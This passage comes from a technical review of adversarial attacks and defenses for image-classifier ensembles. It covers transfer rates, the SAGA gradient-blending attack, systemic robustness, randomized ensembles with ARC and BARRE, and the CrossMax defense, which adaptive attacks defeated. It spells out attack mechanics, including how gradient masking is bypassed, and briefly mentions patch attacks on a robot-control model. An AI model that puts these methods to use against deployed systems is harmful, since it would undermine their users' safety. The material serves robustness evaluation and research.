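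On the diagonal, the attacker used a separately trained copy of the same network. Transfer between families was much lower, and perturbations made for the transformer fooled BiT three times as often as those made for BiT fooled the transformer. On ImageNet, the rates for the largest transformer and the largest BiT model were 26.3% and 13.5%.

Factors other than architecture probably also contribute to these low rates. BiT and ResNet-164 are both convolutional, yet only about a tenth of perturbations transferred between them, while the transformer's perturbations transferred to BiT far more often. The transformer and BiT share pretraining data, which may explain part of that difference.

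Inherited weights can also matter more than the type of network. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) studied spiking networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Some of these networks inherited their weights from convolutional networks, and perturbations made for a convolutional network of the matching design fooled them 98–99% of the time. Perturbations made for a convolutional ResNet fooled two directly trained spiking networks 15% and 67% of the time. SHIELD's shared starting weights raised the same concern. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found that attacks on a robot-control model transferred best from the model it was built on, and less well from more distantly related models.

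Transfer rates also depend on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. Perturbations made for a ResNet-50 with an ordinary momentum attack fooled a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. Attacking four convolutional networks together raised this to 32.2%. The strongest method, which combines gradients from many randomly transformed and shifted copies of the image, reached 90.6% using the ResNet-50 alone. Targeted transfer was harder. The best image-transforming attack made the transformer predict the chosen label 41.5% of the time, and most attacks of this type stayed below 15%. The source network also matters. *Defense That Attacks* found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer better, even between convolutional networks and transformers.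 Mahmood and colleagues' rates are therefore lower bounds on what transfer attacks can achieve.

### The ensemble against black-box attackers

The ensemble consisted of ViT-L-16 and the largest BiT model for each dataset. For every input, it returned the answer of one member picked at random, so its expected accuracy was the average of the two members' accuracies. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this was 98.2%.

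Mahmood and colleagues ran two black-box attacks. In one of them, RayS, the attacker sees only the predicted label and adjusts the perturbation over up to 10,000 queries per image. Under this attack, the ensemble's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random choice of which network answers each query, rather than from low transfer between networks. RayS searches for the point where the label changes, and the search becomes unreliable if the network can change between queries.

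In the other attack, as in the stronger black-box test of ADP, the attacker trained a substitute network on labels obtained by querying the defense. This attacker queried it for all the CIFAR-10 training images. The substitute was a smaller vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K as the members were. The ensemble kept 57% accuracy against perturbations made for the substitute, 26.2 points more than a single model.

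Pretraining the substitute made a large difference. In a preliminary test on ViT-L-16 alone, with a tenth of the training images, the transformer kept 92.4% accuracy when the substitute was not pretrained and 53.0% when it was. A transformer trained on so few images without pretraining is probably a poor classifier, so the difference may reflect the substitute's quality as well as weaknesses it shared with the target.

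The 57% would probably fall against newer transfer methods. An attacker could also train one substitute of each kind and attack the two together.

### SAGA: blending the two members' gradients

Mahmood and colleagues first estimated white-box security from transfer rates. On ImageNet, a perturbation made for the transformer fools it every time but fools BiT only 26.3% of the time. If the ensemble picks one of the two models at random, the attack would succeed 63.15% of the time on average, leaving 36.85% robust accuracy. But this estimate leaves out attacks that target both models jointly.

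Their self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) takes steps of size εₛ, like PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + εₛ · sign( G(xₜ) )

For one convolutional member c and one transformer v, the blended gradient is

G = α_c · ∇ₓL_c + α_v · φ_v ⊙ ∇ₓL_v

L_c and L_v are the two members' losses, α_c and α_v are weights the attacker chooses, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The attacker adds a term for each additional member.

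The attention map φ_v estimates how much each part of the image influences the transformer's answer. For each layer, SAGA averages each attention head's weights with the identity matrix, to account for connections that skip the layer, and sums the results over the heads. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together and multiplies the product by the image.

Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so the map cannot reverse the sign of the transformer's gradient at any pixel. Each step uses only the sign of G, so the map matters mainly where the two members' gradients have opposite signs. There it gives the transformer's gradient more weight in the parts of the image the transformer attends to most.

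#### Why the weights matter

If one member has much larger gradients than the other, it will determine the sign of the summed gradient at nearly every pixel. Suppose that at one pixel BiT's slope is −2 and the transformer's, after multiplication by the map, is +0.001. With equal weights, the sum is negative, so the attack lowers the pixel value and works only against BiT. With weights of 0.0002 for BiT and 0.9998 for the transformer, the two terms become −0.0004 and about +0.001, so the attack raises the pixel value.

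Mahmood and colleagues chose those weights for CIFAR-10. The table shows each member's accuracy on the same attacked images, with equal and tuned weights.

| | ViT, equal weights | BiT, equal weights | ViT, tuned weights | BiT, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 48.9% | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | 56.7% | 0.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% |

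With equal weights on CIFAR-10, SAGA effectively attacked only BiT. The two equal-weight figures for CIFAR-100 look swapped, because the tuned weights there were also higher for the transformer, which should not make BiT easier to fool.

The same method worked on a transformer paired with a ResNet-164. The ResNet needed 99% of the weight, and average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.0%.

SAGA was more effective than both the best single-model attack and a plain sum of the members' gradients. Mahmood and colleagues did not report results for tuned weights without the attention map, so it is unclear how much the map contributed.

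#### Low transfer and low joint robustness together

The paper gives SAGA's success rate, averaged over the two members, as 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, though its figures for the individual members imply 87.3% for ImageNet. These averages are not the share of images that fooled both members.

The members' accuracies set a minimum for the share of perturbations that fooled both. When the attacker blended the members' gradients on ImageNet, the transformer still classified 13.3% of the attacked images correctly and BiT 12.0%, so at least 74.7% fooled both. When the attacker used only the transformer, at most 26.3% did. Blending therefore made the share at least 2.8 times as large, without a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the gain may have been small, from at most 44.7% to at least 48.0%.

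Attacks transferred poorly between the members, but the pair still had low robustness to joint attacks. This is less surprising given how weak each member was alone, since these budgets were more than enough to fool either network on every image. In the linear model, a pair with perpendicular gradients is only modestly harder to fool than one member.

Results from SAGA may also understate how vulnerable these ensembles are. SAGA uses the same weights for every image and step, but the best balance probably changes when one member is fooled before the other. Xu and colleagues built a successor that adjusts the weights at each step and for each pixel to lower the true label's lead over the other labels. MORA, from the same year, also reweights members at each step, for a similar reason.

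Xu and colleagues also point out that published success rates for attacks on ensembles can mean different things. Some studies count an attack as successful if it fools any member, and others only if it fools all of them. Adding a member can only make an ensemble look weaker under the first definition and stronger under the second.

### Systemic adversarial robustness

Transfer tests and joint attacks both measure what a single perturbation can do. An attacker facing a collection of models may instead use several. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for this case. For a pool of M models and a given original input, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is

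SAR = (smallest number of distinct perturbed inputs that together fool the required share of the pool) / M

A model counts as fooled if at least one of the inputs fools it. A low SAR means the models share weaknesses, so a few inputs are enough. If no set of inputs within the budget can fool the required share of models, SAR is 1.

#### A worked example

Finding the smallest number of inputs is a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The items here are models, and each perturbed input supplies the set of models it fools. Suppose a pool has six models, A to F, and the attacker can make only three perturbed versions of an image:

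| Perturbed input | Models it fools |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

If the attacker needs to fool four of the six models, input 1 is enough, and SAR is 1/6. To fool all six, the attacker needs inputs 2 and 3, and SAR is 2/6. If each available input fooled only one model, the attacker would need six inputs to fool all six models, and SAR would be 1. Individual attack success would be 100% in both pools, because each model can be fooled by at least one input.

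For real networks, nobody can list every perturbation and the models it fools. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy search:

1. Run a joint attack on all the models that no earlier input has fooled. For image classifiers, this is PGD on their average loss.
2. Keep the resulting input if it fools at least one of them, and remove the models it fools.
3. If it fools none, attack one remaining model by itself, and set that model aside if this fails too.
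4. Repeat until the inputs have fooled the required share of the pool, or no models remain.

The greedy search can use more inputs than necessary. In the example, it might start with input 1, which fools the most models, and then need both of the other inputs to fool E and F, for a total of three instead of two. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on SAR, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

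Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let k* be the smallest possible number of inputs, k the number the search finds, and τ the number of models to fool. If each joint attack fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would fool, then

k* ≤ k ≤ k* · (1 + ln τ / α)

With 17 models to fool, the estimate can be at most 3.8 times too high if the attack is perfect (α = 1), and 6.7 times too high if α = 0.5. Nobody can measure α for a real attack, so the theorem does not guarantee the accuracy of any particular estimate.

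#### Three pools of digit classifiers

To test whether more varied models have higher SAR, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three pools of 20 classifiers on MNIST.

| Pool | Design of the models | What differs between models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Starting weights and training | 98.3% |
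| High diversity | 16 convolutional, 4 fully connected | Starting weights, training and architecture | 99.2% |

The differences in training included the sample of images, random distortions of those images, and regularization. SAR rose with diversity. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the pool with mixed architectures had a clearly higher SAR than the other two, and it kept its lead at larger budgets.

The high-diversity pool's lead may not come entirely from diversity. Most of its models were convolutional, and they were also more accurate on clean images, so each may have been harder to fool. That would also raise SAR, because an image counts as 1 when the attack cannot fool enough of the models. Testing a pool of 20 identical convolutional networks would show how much of the difference comes from the individual models.

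#### A shared teacher

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 teacher to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and used it to label 240,000 further images of handwritten digits. They then continued training the 20 models of the high-diversity pool on these labeled images and measured the effect on 1,000 MNIST test images.

As this training went on, the number of distinct inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool, or 17 models, fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed. Testing each model alone would have missed that the students had become easier to attack together.

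The cause may be the shared images rather than the teacher. The students had previously trained on different samples of MNIST, but now they all trained on the same large set. If the teacher was as accurate on these images as on MNIST, nearly all its labels were correct. The experiment did not include students trained on the same images with their true labels, so it cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, training different architectures on the same teacher-labeled images made their weaknesses more alike.

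Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. It generally took fewer distinct attacks to compromise a pool of models when they had all been trained further on the outputs of the same stronger model.

#### A pool of systems and an ensemble that votes

SAR describes systems that answer separately, such as products from different companies. An attacker can send them different inputs. In an ensemble, every member sees the same input, so an attack works only if that input fools enough members.

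In the six-model example, two inputs are enough to compromise the pool completely in the sense that SAR measures, because every system is fooled by at least one of them. If the same six models formed an ensemble with a majority vote, input 1 alone could defeat it by fooling four members, provided the four gave the same wrong label. If the ensemble instead required unanimity, it would reject all three inputs, because each leaves at least two members correct.

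If SAR equals 1/M at the share of members that the combining rule requires, one input can fool all of those members together, and so fool the ensemble. If SAR is higher, no single input can, and it makes no difference to the ensemble whether the pool would need three inputs or ten.

In the transformer and BiT pair, one input fooled both members on at least 74.7% of the ImageNet images, so SAR was 1/2 for those images. A tester who used only perturbations made for one member at a time would have needed two inputs for most of them and calculated an SAR of 1.

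## One member chosen at random

A randomized ensemble answers each query with a single member, drawn according to fixed probabilities. The transformer and BiT pair worked this way, and so did DRIFT's four filters. A query needs no more computation than it would with a single network, whereas an ensemble that averages or votes has to run every member. A white-box attacker knows all the members and their probabilities but has to choose the perturbation before the draw.

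If member i answers with probability αᵢ, the expected accuracy on an image x with label y under a perturbation δ is

A(δ) = Σᵢ αᵢ · [ fᵢ(x + δ) = y ]

where the bracket is 1 if member i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes A smallest. Expected robust accuracy is the average of that minimum over the test images.

### What a second member can add

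Suppose two members answer equally often, and an attacker can fool either one on a certain image. If one perturbation fools both, expected accuracy on that image is 0%, so choosing a member at random doesn't help. Otherwise, the attacker has to target one member without knowing which will answer, and expected accuracy is 50%.

Suppose the attacker can fool each of two members on the same 60 of 100 images, but on 20 of those no single perturbation fools both. Expected accuracy is 0% on 40 images, 50% on 20 and 100% on the other 40. The average is 50%, compared with 40% for either member alone. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) calls a similar effect dilution. In that paper's setting, people alter their own data to get a favorable decision, and if they can't game both classifiers, they have to choose one to game.

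### Boosted adversarial training

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a random mixture of two classifiers can outperform any single classifier in the worst case. The second classifier is the best response to the optimal attack on the first, so it usually remains correct under that attack.

The theorem depends on a penalty for attacking, which the usual benchmark tests don't impose. In one version, the attacker incurs a penalty of λ for each image they alter, and the second member is chosen with probability less than λ. The expected gain from fooling only the second member is then smaller than the penalty, so adding that member gives the attacker no worthwhile new targets.

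Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, boosted adversarial training. They adversarially trained one network, made adversarial examples against it from the training images, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. In the main tests, the first network was chosen 80% of the time and the second 20%. Under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the pair had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 it had 40%, compared with 26%. Accuracy on clean images was 2 to 3 points lower.

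The evaluation looked careful. Pinot and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps and maximized the expected loss, Σᵢ αᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), y). They could compute this expectation exactly from the two probabilities, so they didn't need the random sampling that EOT usually involves.

### Why PGD on the expected loss fails

The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so each PGD step is a compromise among them. This suits an attack on an averaging ensemble, where the attacker has to lower the members' combined margin. But when the defense picks one member at random, fooling any single member is a partial success, and the compromise steps can fail to achieve even that.

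If two linear members have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and margins of 1, PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.2 moves midway between the two directions and lowers each margin by 0.85. Both members still classify the input correctly, so expected accuracy stays at 100%. Moving the same distance directly against one member lowers its margin by 1.2, which fools it and cuts expected accuracy to 50%. Fooling both would require a perturbation of length 1.41.

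Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD on an ensemble of linear two-class members is equivalent to attacking, at each step, a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Averaging the members' outputs instead of their losses has the same problem and made little difference in the paper's tests. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already stated that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

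More computation doesn't fix this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag added ten random restarts, measured accuracy on a CIFAR-10 pair rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts found perturbations with a higher expected loss, but those perturbations caused the members to misclassify less often. The check that exposed ADP, adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, would not have revealed the problem. A better warning sign was that PGD on the first member alone lowered accuracy more than PGD on the expected loss.

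### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), visits the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that has the highest probability.
2. Approximate that member as linear around the current image, and find the nearest boundary with another label.
3. Add enough of the direction toward that boundary to cross it, if it is within reach, and rescale the result to the allowed step size.
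4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble. Then move to the next member.

After visiting every member, ARC repeats the process from the new image. In the example above, it moves directly against the first member and fools it. Its next step fools the second member but makes the first correct again, so expected accuracy stays at 50%, the lowest possible at this budget.

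When the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the original image correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that lowers expected accuracy if one exists, but not always the one that lowers it most. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

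### Accuracy before and after ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own pairs with boosted adversarial training. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. "First member" is the adversarially trained network on its own.

| Robust accuracy | First member, PGD | First member, ARC | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
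| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

ARC removed the pair's apparent advantage on every dataset except SVHN. Dbouk and Shanbhag compare the pair under ARC with the first member under PGD, which makes the pair look about 5 points worse on CIFAR-10. When ARC attacks both, the difference is under 2 points. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) also reports that attackers can get around boosted adversarial training.

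Evaluators could have found the problem from the accuracy of the individual members, without a new attack. The second member had 0% robust accuracy against perturbations made for it, so an attacker can fool the first member wherever it is vulnerable and the second everywhere else. The first member answered about 90% of the time in these tests, which limits the CIFAR-10 pair's robust accuracy to at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 54.34%, or about 46.5%. The 61.10% measured with PGD therefore could not have been the pair's true robust accuracy.

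The same calculation shows that ARC can also miss perturbations. On SVHN, ARC reduced the first member's accuracy to 49.01%. The pair's true accuracy must be below 50%, but the pair still scored 52.01% under ARC. The random pair's apparent 3-point advantage on that dataset is therefore a measurement error.

#### DVERGE members used at random

Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked a defense that picks at random among three DVERGE members trained on CIFAR-10. Each member correctly classified about 87% of the images perturbed to fool another member. At a perturbation size of 8/255, PGD on the expected loss reduced accuracy to 43.36%, while ARC reduced it to 14.88%.

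If each perturbation had fooled only one member, accuracy would have been about 67%. At 14.88%, the average perturbation fooled 2.6 of the three.

### What ARC can miss

Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, explain when ARC falls short. They attacked two linear classifiers and found that neither ARC nor PGD on the expected loss was better at every angle between them. When the classifiers had similar weaknesses, PGD found perturbations that fooled both. When the weaknesses pointed in very different directions, PGD could fail to fool either classifier while ARC still fooled one. In between, ARC sometimes fooled only one even though a small region of perturbations would have fooled both.

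Their own attack starts with a small set of fooled members and tries to enlarge it. It has stronger guarantees than ARC when the members are linear two-class classifiers, and in their experiments it was better at fooling several members at once. Earlier accuracy figures based only on ARC may therefore be too high.

### When a random choice beats the best member

In a 2023 follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a second member helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two members' error rates under the best possible attack on each. Let d be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but no single perturbation fools both. A random choice beats the better member if and only if

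d > |e₁ − e₂|

The best probabilities are then 50/50, and the ensemble's error rate is

½ (e₁ + e₂ − d)

The gain over the better member is half the amount by which d exceeds the gap between the error rates. If d does not exceed that gap, the defender should always use the better member.

Unequal probabilities, such as 80/20, never give higher expected accuracy than both an even split and no randomness. On the images counted in d, the attacker targets whichever member answers more often, so any imbalance helps the attacker. On all other images, expected accuracy changes linearly with the probabilities.

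Boosted adversarial training makes the condition hard to meet. On CIFAR-10 the second member's error rate was 100% and the first's was about 58% under ARC, so d would have to exceed 42% of all images. Because perturbations tend to transfer, Dbouk and Shanbhag expect d to be small in practice.

For M members with error rates e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e_M, they proved that the ensemble's error rate e satisfies

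minₖ (eₖ / k) ≤ e ≤ e_M

The upper bound means that a random choice is never worse than the worst member. Averaging logits has no such guarantee, since the average can be wrong even when every member is robust. The lower bound limits the gain, so two members can at best halve the better one's error rate, and five equally robust members can at best divide theirs by five. A second member with more than twice the first one's error rate can't help.

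### BARRE

The same paper introduces BARRE, a boosting algorithm for training randomized ensembles. The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later member starts from the previous one's weights and trains on images perturbed to fool the whole random ensemble, including the new member. By contrast, boosted adversarial training left its second member defenseless because it trained that member only on attacks against the first.

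BARRE also adjusts the probabilities as it trains. It attacks the current ensemble, counts how often each member fails, and shifts probability away from those that fail most.

The table shows accuracy under ARC on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In the third column, the members are adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Random choice among independent networks | BARRE |
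|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Most of the improvement came from having several hardened networks to choose from, and BARRE added only 0.3 to 1.6 points to that. Its clearer advantage is efficiency. With four members, it came within 0.1 points of the robust accuracy of a boosted ensemble that averages its members, while using a quarter of the computation per query.

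These gains are far below the theoretical limit. Five ResNet-20 members, each with the first one's error rate of 58%, could reach 88% robust accuracy. This BARRE ensemble could not have reached 88%, because it misclassified about 24% of clean images, but it still fell well short of the accuracy that those errors allow.

Two BARRE members raised the ResNet-20 accuracy only from 41.99% to 44.38%, and the two-member formula suggests why. If the members were equally robust, d was 4.8% of the images. An attacker could fool each member on 58% of the images, so on more than nine-tenths of the vulnerable images some perturbation fooled both. If ARC missed some perturbations that fool both, the true overlap is larger.

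### Results from 2025 and 2026

Dbouk and Shanbhag's bounds compare a randomized ensemble with its own members. Beating the best possible single classifier is harder, and with two classes a randomized ensemble can't do it if the single classifier is unrestricted and the attacker faces no penalty for attacking. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes which deterministic classifiers can match a randomized ensemble.

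With three classes, choosing a member at random can be more robust than using any single classifier. Suppose images A, B and C belong to different classes, and any two of them can be altered into the same image within the attack budget, but all three cannot. A single classifier has to give each of these shared images one label, so it can be robust on at most one of the three originals.

Now suppose the ensemble has two members. The first labels the image between A and B as A, the one between B and C as B, and the one between C and A as C. The second gives each image the other label. An attacker can fool either member on all three originals, but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing a member at random with equal probability therefore gives the right label half the time under attack, compared with a third for the best single classifier, even though each member has 0% robust accuracy on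 its own.

This arrangement is possible with an ℓ2 budget but not an ℓ∞ one, because ℓ∞ neighborhoods always share a common point if every pair of them overlaps. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data for which the advantage of randomness approaches 50 percentage points. But these cases are artificial, and all of them require images of different classes within 2ε of each other. If the classes are farther apart, a single classifier can in principle be perfectly robust, and randomness cannot improve on it.

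The newest defense of this kind has no white-box test. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (June 2026) train each member on a different subset of the input features and let a random group of members answer each query. Using synthetic data, they measure robustness by how many queries a black-box attacker needs to get a malicious input labeled benign. As with RayS, random answers can disrupt such a search, but an attacker with access to all the members doesn't need those queries.

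## Layers of one network used as members

Choosing one member at random saves computation, but the defender still has to train and store every network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built all the members from a single network by attaching a small classifier to each of its layers. Without adversarial training, combinations of three such networks reportedly reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adaptive attacks later reduced the robust accuracy of a demonstration version to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

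*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) had already built an ensemble from one network by adding random noise inside it and combining the answers from 50 runs. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by about 8 points over a single run under weak attacks but lowered it under strong ones. The researchers suspected that a strong attack fools most of the noisy versions, so the majority is wrong where a single run might be right by luck. Those members all used the same layers and differed only in their noise, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan's members also differ in how many of the layers they use.

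### Four resolutions and a classifier on each layer

The defense first makes four copies of a 32×32 CIFAR photograph, at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels. It scales them back to the same size and stacks them into one input with 12 color channels instead of three. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds noise several times larger than the attacker's budget, and slightly changes the contrast and color, all at random. The idea came from human vision, because the eye constantly makes tiny movements and sees sharply only at the center.

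For their main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and trained a linear probe on each layer. A linear probe is a single layer of weights that turns the activations into class scores. Each probe, together with all the layers below it, is one ensemble member.

### What an attack on one layer does to the others

To find out whether these members share weaknesses, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes of an ordinary ResNet-152, without the multi-resolution input, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. An attack on one probe cut that probe's accuracy to zero but otherwise affected mainly nearby layers. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and attacks on one group left the other two largely intact. An attack on the network's final output raised the probability of the attacker's label only in the last few layers, so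 most layers still classified an altered image of a dog as a dog.

They call this effect "adversarial layer de-correlation", or low transfer in this report's terms. It occurs even though the members share almost all their weights. For example, the member at layer 50 contains every layer that the member at layer 30 uses. Similar weights are therefore a poor guide to whether perturbations transfer.

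A joint attack on all the probes may still work when attacks transfer poorly between layers, and a shared design may help the attacker. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that standard PGD, even without averaging over random draws, could fool every member of a randomized ensemble at once when the members had the same architecture and ordinary training.

Low transfer between layers seems to have added little robustness by itself in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments. When they averaged the layers' logits, robust accuracy disappeared at a budget of around 3/255, about the same as for the last layer alone. But averaging is a weak test of whether low transfer helps, since a few badly fooled layers can outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a combining rule, CrossMax, to prevent this, and with it some robust accuracy remained at 5/255.

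### How CrossMax combines the members

CrossMax has three steps. If zₙ(c) is member n's logit for class c, it computes

A: aₙ(c) = zₙ(c) − the highest logit member n gives to any class

B: bₙ(c) = aₙ(c) − the highest a(c) that any member gives to class c

Y(c) = the median of bₙ(c) over all members

and chooses the class with the highest Y. For layers, which are not equally accurate, it uses the third-highest value instead of the median. The inspiration was the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid doesn't set the price.

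Suppose an attacker has thoroughly fooled one of three members:

| | Cat | Dog | Cat after step A | Dog after step A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Member 3, fooled | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

Averaging the logits gives 3 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", so the fooled member determines the answer. CrossMax's step B changes nothing here because the best score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". Raising member 3's "dog" logit from 20 to 200 would not change this answer.

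#### Why step B misleads PGD

As a side effect of step B, the formulas give "cat" a median of exactly 0 whenever more than half the members rank it first. This median stays at 0 when the image changes slightly, so it gives the attacker no gradient. The attacker can then only work on the other classes, and the final score of each is its median minus its best score.

Suppose all three members answer "cat", and "dog" trails by 1, 3 and 6. The final score for "dog" is −3 − (−1) = −2. An attacker can raise it by moving the second member closer to "dog" or by moving the first member further away. If PGD moves each by 1, "dog" trails by 2, 2 and 6, and its final score is 0, level with "cat". PGD has apparently succeeded, but no member is close to answering "dog", and the first member has moved further from it.

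With the median, step B can change the answer only when no class is the first choice of more than half the members, but it changes the gradient far more often. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the steps on ten separately fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with neither step, 4% with step A alone, and 22% when step A was followed by step B, which distorts the gradient.

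### The reported accuracy

For the main tests they used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses. None of the networks in this table had adversarial training.

| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network alone | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Layers of that network | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three checkpoints from one training run | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Three layer ensembles from separate runs | 71.9% | 48.2% |

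Light adversarial training raised the last row to 78.1% and 51.3%, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best entries at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so each could be off by about 8 points by chance.

The gain in the third row should have raised suspicion. Combining its members added 27 points on CIFAR-10, more than twice as much as combining the layers. But these members are copies of one network saved after each of the last three passes through the training data, so they must be nearly identical and share nearly all their weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call the gain somewhat surprising. Step B could explain it. Members with identical scores would give every class a final score of exactly 0, so when members are nearly identical, the attacker's loss depends on tiny differences between them.

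The same results table also gives accuracy after each of AutoAttack's two component attacks, and these figures are lower than the headline ones. For the best CIFAR-100 ensemble, accuracy after the second attack is 37.3%, compared with a headline figure of 48.2%. This is probably because AutoAttack counts an image as lost once the ensemble misclassifies it on a single random draw, while the headline figure comes from classifying the finished images again with new draws. If so, about a third of the attack's successes failed on a new draw.

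Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, replacing the selection of a high-ranking score with a plain mean lowered robust accuracy from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if the selection had been masking gradients. But step B and the random noise were still in place, and both can also interfere with gradients.

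Their other evidence was that an attack allowed to change the image a great deal produced recognizable pictures, such as a pear divided into two apples, instead of noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial images make sense to people will also be robust.

### Tests that avoided the masking

KellerJordan's *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* tests the CrossMax combining rule with a short program. The program trains ten separate networks and combines them both by CrossMax and as a standard ensemble. It then attacks each combination with PGD and tests the altered images on both.

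| Perturbation made for | Accuracy of CrossMax | Accuracy of standard ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The images made to attack CrossMax rarely fooled the standard ensemble either, so PGD had failed to find harmful perturbations. Those made to attack the standard ensemble fooled both. The attack that ignored CrossMax was therefore 76 points more effective against it than the one aimed at it, a clear sign of gradient masking. This experiment shows that CrossMax gave these ten networks no real protection, but it did not test the multi-resolution input, and its members were separate networks rather than layers. KellerJordan also gives no perturbation budget.

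Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) attacked the full defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. EOT can handle the spikes that randomness adds to the defense's loss surface, but a single PGD run could still get stuck in the local minimum described earlier. Their attack therefore ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each refining the result of the last.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy close to zero. That figure was wrong because of a programming error, but the corrected attack still removed most of the defense's apparent robustness:

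| Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
| After the corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |

The attacked model was a demonstration version that Fort had released, which probably explains why its 62% matches none of the figures in the original paper. The result is also evidence against treating recognizable adversarial images as a sign of robustness, because this defense produced them and still failed on most images.

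### The error and Fort's reply

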